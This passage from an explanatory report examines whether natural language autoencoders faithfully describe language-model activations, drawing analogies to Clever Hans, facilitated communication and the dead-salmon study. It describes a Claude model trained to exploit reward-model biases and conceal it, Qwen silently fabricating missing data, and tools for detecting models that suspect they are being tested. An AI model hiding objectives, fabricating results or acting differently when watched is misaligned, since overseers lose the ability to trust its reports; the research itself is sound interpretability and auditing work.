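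Which explanation is right affects what a reader can trust in the description. If a few true words about the ending make the recovery possible, the reader can rely on those words and discount the rest. But a claim that clearly helps the recovery may still be false if the false claims themselves carry information.

The 0.7% does not estimate how accurate ordinary NLAs are, since NLAs aren't normally trained on falsehoods. The project also used only one small, fairly old model. The Opus 4.6 tool makes far more accurate claims than either of these NLAs, although its FVE is only 0.61. But anyone who compared only the final scores of 0.68 and 0.70 could not have known that one tool's claims were almost all wrong.

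### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a problem would remain even without codes or deliberate falsehoods. In their view, recovery tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but an explanation also has to be right about what the activation does.

The paper gives the example of a state that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which a verbalizer describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The description's mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would make no difference to the recovery. Replacing that part with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructor's estimate, with no penalty for the claim being false.

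Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up. A witness can describe a man well enough for the police to pick him out without knowing what he did on the night in question.

The two parts of a description are not always easy to separate. If a model's suspicion of a test helps distinguish its activation from others, then mentioning the suspicion helps identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words can affect the recovery, and that researchers have changed a model's behaviour by editing such words and steering with the result. They reply that the words get credit for identifying the right activation even if they describe it wrongly.

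Suppose an activation represents only that a prompt is formatted like a benchmark. If the verbalizer writes "the model suspects a test" for every such prompt, the reconstructor can learn that the phrase stands for benchmark formatting. It would then recover the activation just as well as if the model really were suspicious. A high FVE is therefore little reason to believe the claim about suspicion, though this does not make the claim false.

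### Ruling out a single false claim

Training compares the reconstructor's estimate only with the real activation and doesn't reward a description for ruling out false alternatives. Denamganaï therefore predicted that descriptions would identify activations well but be poor at distinguishing true accounts of an activation from false ones.

To test this, Denamganaï used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turned the verbalizer's description of a conversation and several rival descriptions into activations. The original description beat a rival if its reconstructed activation was closer in direction to the real one.

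The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. The harder rivals were copies of the original with one claim changed, such as replacing trademark compliance with copyright compliance as the subject of the user's question. The original beat these copies 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

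Reconstruction error may carry a weak signal of whether a description is true. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that the new claim was false, the original description had the lower error only 48% to 51% of the time. But wording affected the error much more than truth did. Changing one claim increased the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The paraphrases changed more words, which probably explains much of the difference.

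Denamganaï may have made the reconstructor look worse than it is by treating the verbalizer's own description as the true one. Released NLAs make so many unsupported claims that many of these comparisons may have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have to guess in those cases. But the test also favored the reconstructor by comparing its estimates with the real activation, a comparison that a human reader of the description could not make.

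Dingeto also tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B without assuming that its descriptions were true. Changing a specific claim noticeably worsened the recovery of the activation for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure is a minimum because the method is not very sensitive. It detected only 28% of the topics in a check where the activations did contain them.

Hiding all the content words in the description reduced the recovery score from 0.84 to 0.04, whereas paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.75. The reconstructor therefore needed the description's general subject but almost none of its specific facts. Part of the reason may be that the activations contained few of those facts, since a probe could find few specific details in them.

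### What recovery does tell us

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They do not claim that a good score proves a description true.

The researchers do have evidence that recovery and truth are connected. When they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, deleting a true claim harmed recovery more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting one related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a "weak per-claim verifier".

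Šekrst and Geld think these results show that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, not to whether it is true. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. They add that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, which counts against the idea that the reward favours true ones.

If true claims improve recovery more than false ones on average, a close recovery still gives some support to a description's general meaning, though very little to any one sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what information to expect, and the descriptions revealed more of it as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 tool's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

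The evidence against private codes in large NLAs is better. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. When Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite descriptions, the reconstructor's estimate typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would if a different activation were described. But one rewrite in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, even though a judge had found no change in meaning.

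These tests could miss a code based on meanings instead of particular words. In the toy example, a reconstructor that is a language model might learn that anything about whales stands for dogs. "Large marine mammals" or the French "baleines" would then work as well as "whales". A separately trained reconstructor like Dingeto's is a better check, because it has had no chance to learn the code.

### Training the target model to be readable

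Dingeto proposes a different remedy, called RECAP, which changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. While the target model learns to predict text, simple linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. Training reduces the combined loss:

L = L(text) + w × L(facts)

L(text) measures the model's errors in predicting the next token, L(facts) measures the errors in reading the chosen facts, and w sets how much L(facts) counts. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple predictor can read. Afterwards, a researcher can train a new probe to read the facts and use it to check a verbalizer's descriptions.

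In the story models, new probes read the chosen details perfectly. New verbalizers also stated them correctly almost every time, without codes, and put Mia in the forest with her compass. The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model. About 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP, so more than half of its claims were still false. The probe was more reliable, scoring a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

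Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing each false word to lower the recovery score as little as possible. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while without RECAP it did no better than guessing.

However, the resulting model predicts text slightly less well. Dingeto measures this loss in nats. An extra loss of x nats multiplies the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by a geometric average of e⁻ˣ.

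| What stays readable | Extra loss in nats | Fall in that probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen story details | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 64 words, Pythia-160M | 0.010 | 1% |
| 512 words, Pythia-160M | 0.14 to 0.20 | 13% to 18% |

RECAP's drawback is too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words but substantial with 512, and a model's possible thoughts are far more varied than a list of 512 words. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Developers have to retrain a finished model to add RECAP. RECAP also made no difference to words outside the chosen list.

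A fact that a probe can read from the activations may also have no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations at the point where the probe reads them, the model's behaviour barely changed.

Using RECAP to check claims about suspicion would be even harder, because the predictors need correct answers to learn from, and nobody has those for suspicion. Developers could train the predictors on whether each text really was a test, but that might teach the model to recognise tests, which would make its behaviour in tests a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

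## What do earlier cases of mistaken interpreters show?

People trusted interpreters who supplied their own messages long before anyone built a verbalizer. Some of these interpreters helped disabled people type, one questioned a horse, and many were people explaining their own choices. Nearly all were sincere, and their results looked convincing until somebody ran a test in which the supposed source could not have provided the answer.

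### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Advocates of the technique believed that the facilitator only steadied the movement. Many of the clients were autistic, and some who had shown little sign of being able to read seemed to type whole sentences.

Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using the technique in 1991. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues tested it there, expecting to find some evidence that it worked, and published their results in 1993. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website that opposes the technique, describes the study in detail. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the technique. With their help, all 12 clients had seemed to type at least single words reliably, and nine had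 seemed to type full sentences or hold long conversations.

The researchers put up a screen so that the client and the facilitator could see different pictures of everyday objects, then asked the client to type what was in the picture. If the client's picture shows a cup, the possible results are:

| What the facilitator sees | Typed if the client is the author | Typed if the facilitator is the author |
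| --- | --- | --- |
| The same cup | cup | cup |
| No picture | cup | a guess |
| A shoe | cup | shoe |

Ordinary conversations resemble the first row because the facilitator usually knows what they are about, so even many successful conversations could not show who was writing.

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that pairs of clients and facilitators named the client's picture correctly when both people saw the same picture, and only then. Judges unfamiliar with the technique found no clearly correct answer in 180 trials, a total that presumably excludes trials with matching pictures. When the pictures differed, the pairs sometimes typed the name of the facilitator's picture. Their other answers were unintelligible or were real words unrelated to the client's picture.

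Defenders of the technique object that autistic people can have trouble finding words, especially under pressure. That difficulty might explain a wrong answer, but not how a client could name a picture on the other side of a screen. In 2014, Saloviita and colleagues tested 11 more pairs in familiar surroundings, with staff the clients knew. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same website, includes their experiment and concludes that no reliably controlled study has shown clients communicating independently.

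The Schenectady facilitators had not cheated, and the results devastated them. People can make small movements without intending to, which is also how they move the pointer on a Ouija board. A facilitator who expects the next letter to be U may push slightly towards it, feel the client's hand move, and believe the client chose the letter. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that believing in the technique makes a facilitator more likely to get it to work.

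The typed messages could not correct this mistake. Before the study, facilitators explained its purpose to the clients and asked whether they would take part, and every client typed a positive answer with the facilitator's help. (The researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.) Wheeler and colleagues later remarked that messages typed this way were unlikely to cast doubt on the technique. For the same reason, a researcher would learn very little by asking a verbalizer whether it was reading the activation.

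The tests established who was writing but did not measure what the clients could think. A client who could not type "cup" might still have recognised a cup. Concluding from these results that the clients had nothing to say would be underattribution, based on no better evidence than the facilitators had for their view.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. If someone asked him for 3 + 4, Hans tapped his hoof seven times. He also answered other people when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. In 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director looked for deliberate signals and found none.

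The psychologist Oskar Pfungst looked for unintentional signals and described his tests in the book *Clever Hans* (1907). In one test, Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card, but only 8% of the time when the questioner had not. In another, Pfungst whispered one number into the horse's ear and von Osten whispered a second, so only Hans had heard both. Hans added them correctly in 3 of 31 attempts, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the answer.

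Pfungst found that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans then began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads moved up a little, and Hans stopped. Hans did badly when blinkers hid the questioner. Pfungst then played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while volunteers thought of a number. Almost all of the 25 volunteers gave the same signal without knowing it.

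So the questioner supplied the answer and then mistook it for the horse's own. Jo found that the wording of a question can influence an activation oracle in a similar way. Von Osten couldn't have written down a movement he didn't know he was making, but a researcher's wording is on record, so others can test its effect.

Hans was unusually good at noticing head movements that most spectators missed. The people who credited him with arithmetic also overlooked this skill.

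### A dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Nobody was fooled, because the researchers staged the experiment as a warning.

The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each that normally reflects changes in blood oxygen. The researchers compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They called a voxel active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold, and several of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

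With that many tests, some voxels will almost certainly pass by chance. The expected number is 8,064 × 0.001, or about 8. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9997

Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals, so false alarms often come in groups. The researchers' three-voxel minimum for clusters therefore did little to exclude them. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at thresholds much more lenient than usual.

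In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the 2008 brain-imaging studies in *NeuroImage* and 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* had made such a correction. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold also hides real activity. In signal detection terms, it changes the bias without improving sensitivity.

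Random noise made the salmon's voxels appear active, and the task determined how they would be interpreted. If the salmon had been shown pictures of food, a researcher could have called the same voxels a response to food. A researcher who searches thousands of verbalizer descriptions for suspicion runs a similar risk of mistaking noise for a finding. If a verbalizer wrongly mentions suspicion at one token in 1,000, a 10,000-token conversation will contain about ten false reports. Correcting for this is harder than correcting a brain scan because nobody knows the verbalizer's false-alarm rate, and its mistakes may recur on particular kinds of text.

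### Pictures from brain scans

Systems that turn brain scans into pictures work much like verbalizers. One component translates brain activity into a list of numbers that represents an image, and an image generator turns that list into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two such systems whose lifelike pictures resembled the photographs people viewed in the scanner.

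The researchers gave one of them scrambled data. They took each voxel's readings for all the test photographs and shuffled them, so that each reading was realistic but the combination did not correspond to any photograph. They then copied a selection procedure from the original study of that system, which was to generate five pictures and keep the one most like the photograph the person had seen. Some of the chosen pictures were still convincing. (The original study of the other system did not select its pictures this way.)

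Choosing the best picture this way relies on outside knowledge of the answer, since the pictures must be compared with the correct one. It can also make chance matches look like skill. If each picture has a one-in-five chance of passing as a match by luck, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will pass 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time.

The photographs also made the task easier. They fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the photographs used for testing closely resembled those used for training. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data, the translating component often placed none of the missing group's photographs correctly. On a different set of images without this overlap, the systems turned simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else.

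Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly recognise a familiar category and make up the rest. The brain data may therefore have indicated only that the picture showed a giraffe, with the generator filling in the details. They also found that an older method produced faithful pictures on both sets of images, but Yukiyasu Kamitani, who led the research, had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

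*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) treats Clever Hans and these pictures as examples of one mistake. People are impressed that a system found the right answer among a huge number of possibilities, when it could give only a few answers. If a system can produce only 40 kinds of picture, all equally often, it will produce the right kind by chance once in 40 attempts, but a correct picture of a giraffe seems astonishing to someone who imagines every possible photograph.

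They measure the strength of the evidence with the same kind of fraction used for LaMDA's transcripts. Here it is the probability of a convincing picture if its content came from the brain, divided by the probability if it did not. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. The fraction is about 1.06, so a realistic appearance is very weak evidence that the content came from the brain. Suppose instead that the test is whether someone can use the picture to pick out the right photograph from 100. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the fraction is 90.

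An identification test can still mislead if it measures similarity the same way the system did when making the picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a system whose pictures looked substantially different from the photographs. When the researchers compared the features the system had used to build the pictures, the pictures matched the right photograph better than a wrong one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they compared pixels instead, the result was close to chance. These figures come from their reanalysis of another group's study, which they say was still under review. A reconstructor trained alongside its verbalizer may score a description too highly for a similar reason.

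### A decoder that passed its tests

A system can combine brain data with a text generator and still get its content from the brain. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a decoder that turns brain activity into sentences. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) explains that they trained it on recordings from three people who had listened to 16 hours of stories. A language model proposes ways to continue the text, and a second model predicts the brain activity each one would cause. The decoder keeps the most likely continuations, according to The Decoder's *AI system reconstructs words from brain data*.

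A language model can match some of a story by luck, so Tang and colleagues compared the decoder's text with text the language model had produced without brain data. The decoder's text was much closer to the story. *Language Generation from Human Brain Activities* (2023) reports a similar result for another system, BrainLLM, which also did better than a language model with no brain input.

Two further tests provide even better evidence that Tang's decoder relied on the listener's brain activity. It failed when the researchers trained it on one person and used it on another, and when listeners ignored the story and named animals in their heads instead. The language model could write fluent English in both tests, so if it had been generating the story by itself, changing the brain or the listener's attention would have made no difference.

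The decoder still got details wrong. One participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the output was "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoder kept the general meaning but changed who was speaking and how far the person had got in learning to drive. So evidence that an interpreter gets the gist from its source doesn't justify trusting its exact words.

### People's accounts of themselves

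People can also misinterpret their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

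If the participants looked from left to right and the last pair seemed softest, "it felt softer" could be a true report of an impression caused by its position. For more general evidence, Nisbett and Wilson described several experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in that situation. These outsiders suggested much the same reasons as the participants had given, so the participants may have relied on common beliefs about why people do things, without observing the causes of their own behaviour. The same doubt applies to a verbalizer if an ordinary language model answers as well from the text as the verbalizer does from activations.

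Split-brain patients provide a more direct test. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy, so researchers can show a picture to only one half. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The researchers knew that the snow had prompted him to choose the shovel, and that the half of his brain giving the explanation had not seen the snow. Such patients are rare, and we can't tell from a few striking examples how often other people's explanations are wrong.

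In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on people without brain damage. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or at most about a quarter if later reports of suspicion are included. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

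Participants' explanations of swapped choices were about as detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones. This effect, called choice blindness, means that the wording of an explanation may not show that it is a confabulation. But it doesn't prove that the explanations of real choices were false. Participants were also looking at the photograph as they answered, so they may have been accurately describing what they liked about that face.

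The cases differ in how closely they resemble a verbalizer reading an activation:

| Case | Who or what supplied the content | Control that revealed it | Similarity to verbalizers | Difference from verbalizers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitated communication | The facilitator | Different pictures for client and facilitator | The interpreter can add content without any intent to deceive | Verbalizers do get some information from the target |
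| Clever Hans | The questioner | A questioner who did not know the answer | A question can suggest its own answer | The wording is on record, so others can test it |
| Dead salmon | Random noise, with a meaning taken from the task | Correction for the number of tests | A long search turns up false alarms | A verbalizer's errors are not purely random |
| Brain-image reconstruction | The image generator, and people who selected the best pictures | Scrambled brain data and unfamiliar images | A correct theme comes with invented details | Researchers know which photograph the person saw, but not what a model suspects |
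| People's accounts of themselves | Common beliefs about why people act | Outsiders' guesses, split-brain tests and swapped photographs | A plausible reason can replace the real cause | A verbalizer is a separate model, and researchers can choose exactly what it receives |

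## Which tests tell a real reading from a projected one?

Pfungst traced the source of Clever Hans's answers by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know. Testing a verbalizer is harder because researchers cannot directly check what a language model suspects, so they have used less direct tests. They have analysed networks that contain nothing worth reporting, planted facts for their tools to find, and predicted how descriptions should change when conditions change. They have also edited descriptions to see whether the target model's behaviour changes accordingly, and looked for evidence outside the tool that confirms its descriptions.

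### Networks with nothing to find

The idea of testing an explanation method on an untrained network comes from work on image classifiers. A saliency map colours the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's learned weights are replaced with random ones. If a map outlines a bird just as well with random weights, the outline comes from the photograph.

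The paper's title refers to the salmon in the brain scanner, and its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each review was positive. Some components correlated with the answer, though correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A simple probe also predicted the answer better than chance, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and "wonderful" is more common in positive reviews.

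*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with both guessing and the results from a random network. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network and 70% of the time on a random one, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Then only 10 of the 30 percentage points above chance depend on what the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. A language model described each component the autoencoder found, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a snippet activated that component. A good score suggests that the description fits.

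The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, "dog" starts with the same numbers each time, so a component can respond to it consistently. "The word dog" is then a correct description of the component, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs.

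Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks better. It is the entropy of the words that activate a component:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the component's total activity that falls on word i. A component that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" has an entropy of 2, which suggests something closer to a concept. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The researchers stress that they are criticizing the usual scores, and that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful components in trained networks.

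This test is awkward to run on a natural language autoencoder, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, and a copy of a random network can't write English. Researchers can instead give the verbalizer activations that lack the relevant information, as Jo did with recipes and Jakkli and colleagues did with complete and incomplete problems. If the tool still reports a suspicion, it didn't come from the activation. A tool that reports no suspicion has avoided one kind of false alarm, but it could still describe a real activation wrongly.

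A method can also pass a test on one model and fail it on another. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute an activation for each. A common way to interpret these models is to apply the final classification step to every patch and see which patches score highest for a label such as "elephant". The object's patches outscored the background in 98.4% of images in one ordinary classifier, but in only 2.0% in a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Several accurate classifiers also had inverted maps, in which the background outscored the object. Someone who had checked the method only on the first model might conclude from CLIP's maps that it recognises elephants by the grass around them.

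### Planted answers

Researchers can also plant something in a model and see whether the tool finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most ambitious test of this kind used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

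An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to work out why the target behaved oddly. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could succeed by talking to the target and reading descriptions of its activations, without seeing its training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions then included a phrase like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

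An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data. These agents mostly looked in data from the later stages. But when agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. An NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. The choice of layer mattered too, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended an earlier marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but rewards the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

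The audit leaves the source of the information uncertain. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It could have received an activation about chocolate and supplied the rest from memory. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, since both models learned it from the same documents, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the target was representing when it wrote the recipe. Researchers could check by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned biased reward models, the verbalizer would be the source.

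Bazzani and Mossing designed several tests around questions an auditor might ask. Their tests of latent knowledge, which include guessing a writer's native language, cover information that the target can't reliably report when it reads the text. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 could still answer much more accurately than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text still contained clues that a capable enough reader could use, and the verbalizer may have used them.

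Their test of misleading hints concerns the target's behaviour instead. Qwen read 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly when the researchers removed the mark, so the hint had misled it. In other cases it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge read a description of the activation at the last square and had to decide whether the hint had misled Qwen.

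The correct answer here depends on what Qwen does without the hint, which isn't in the text. The set contained 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty, so the judge couldn't do well just by noticing that a question was hard. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off. None of the researchers' changes to the tool clearly helped.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by Adam Karvonen and three colleagues, uses the same kind of evidence for a wider range of explanations. The researchers collected claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaved in a certain way. One claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would affect whether the model misstated the function's range. They then made the edits and counted a claim as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points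 more or less common, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims had seemed promising enough to test, so being plausible was not enough for a claim to count as true.

Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other tools that read activations did no better on this task than a method that used only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a description could be accurate about the activation but explain the model's behavior poorly.

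### Unspoken steps and invented records

A related test looks for intermediate reasoning that a model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 4,913 mathematics problems and told it to answer immediately with a number. They took the activation just before each answer and sampled five descriptions of it. A judge then checked whether at least one of the five mentioned a method that could plausibly have produced the answer, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates the solutions of an equation to its coefficients.

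A plausible method may not be the one Qwen used. A verbalizer that recovered only "quadratic equation" could name Vieta's formula because textbooks often do, and taking the best of five gives it more chances to guess right. Wrong answers would make a stricter test, because the particular slip behind a strange wrong answer would be much harder to guess than a standard route to a correct one.

To test for silent fabrication, the researchers wrote 62 office tasks that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept those in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value without disclosing it. The judge then looked for descriptions suggesting that the information was fake, such as "mock license records". On transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of descriptions counted as reporting it.

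That low false-alarm rate makes a report of fabrication fairly informative. Still, Qwen might have represented only that a tool had failed and that it should write a licence number next, and the verbalizer might have inferred the fabrication from a trace of that failure in the activation. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the translation tool.

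Adding a concept to the target's activations gives a better check on where a reading comes from, because the concept need not appear anywhere in the text. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts while Qwen read ordinary documents. The tool's final round of training rewarded claims that a judge could verify against the text. This made the tool worse at reporting the added concepts, perhaps because a judge who sees only the text would think they were invented. Training a verbalizer to avoid false claims about a text could therefore make it miss thoughts that the text doesn't reveal.

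Longer training had mixed effects as well. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the tool kept getting better at finding secret words and added concepts but got worse at describing mathematical methods and identifying a book's historical period. Recovery of the activation kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information useful to an auditor barely helps the reconstructor, so training replaces it with information that helps more. A developer who kept the version with the best recovery score could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

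### Changing the conditions

These planted answers don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't observe such a suspicion directly, so they tested whether reports of it changed as a real one should. For each transcript, they described 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated that the model thought it was being tested.

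The researchers first compared tests with real use. They counted two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as suspecting a test, and treated that rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Its written responses showed suspicion more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail test.

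With only two false alarms in 50 cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so a rate of 6% on an evaluation is not clearly above the noise floor. Both false alarms were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure can respond to the topic of testing when nobody is testing the model.

The rule that one description is enough also magnifies small differences. If each description has a false-alarm rate of q, and the errors are independent, the proportion of transcripts that wrongly count as aware is

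1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

The chance that a transcript has at least one description that mentions a test by mistake is about 5% when the chance for each description, q, is 1 in 1,000, but about 39% when q is 1 in 100. If text that looks like an exam makes the verbalizer slightly more likely to make this mistake, the transcript rate could rise a lot. The errors are probably not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but a small difference between descriptions could still produce a large difference between transcripts.

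The researchers then steered the model with a vector made by subtracting its activations on a control prompt from those on a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding the vector increased reported awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced reported awareness on all six. This is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. But the vector comes from a statement about testing, so when it is added, the verbalizer's descriptions may reflect what the researchers inserted. The reductions are more informative about the unaltered model because they suggest that something similar was already there to remove.

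Finally, the researchers asked Claude to make the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic. One original prompt was a multiple-choice question about which of four compounds matched some laboratory data. In the new version, a chatty user has just made the compound and asks for help identifying it. Reported awareness was lower or unchanged on every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

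### Suspicion or an exam-like prompt?

Šekrst and Geld object that these results do not show that the model believed it was being tested. The activations might represent only that a prompt is artificial or resembles a benchmark, and that representation would change in the same direction each time. The chemistry example has this problem, because the rewrite removed the lettered options as well as making the situation more realistic.

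In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested a similar objection to linear probes. She trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish tests from real use. In the usual training, every test has a rigid benchmark format and every real request is conversational. In her alternative, paired training, tests and real requests each appear in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

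| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect, so the probe seems to have been detecting the rigid layout, not the tone.

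*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes paired training as recovering a genuine signal about context. This may overstate the result, because the paired probe trained on examples from all four sets and could have learned to recognise the sets themselves. The conversational test items were also only the opening lines of dialogues from one dataset, which may contain very little to indicate a test.

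Devbunova's results come from probes on a much smaller model, so they do not prove that Anthropic's NLA makes the same mistake, but they do show how to test for it. Researchers could give Opus 4.6 real users' questions in benchmark format, along with tests disguised as ordinary requests that contain some other clue that they are tests, such as an implausible coincidence. If the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test only when the prompt was in benchmark format, Šekrst and Geld's alternative would look right. If those mentions depended on the other clue, regardless of format, it would be harder to argue that the activations represented only the format.

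### Editing a description

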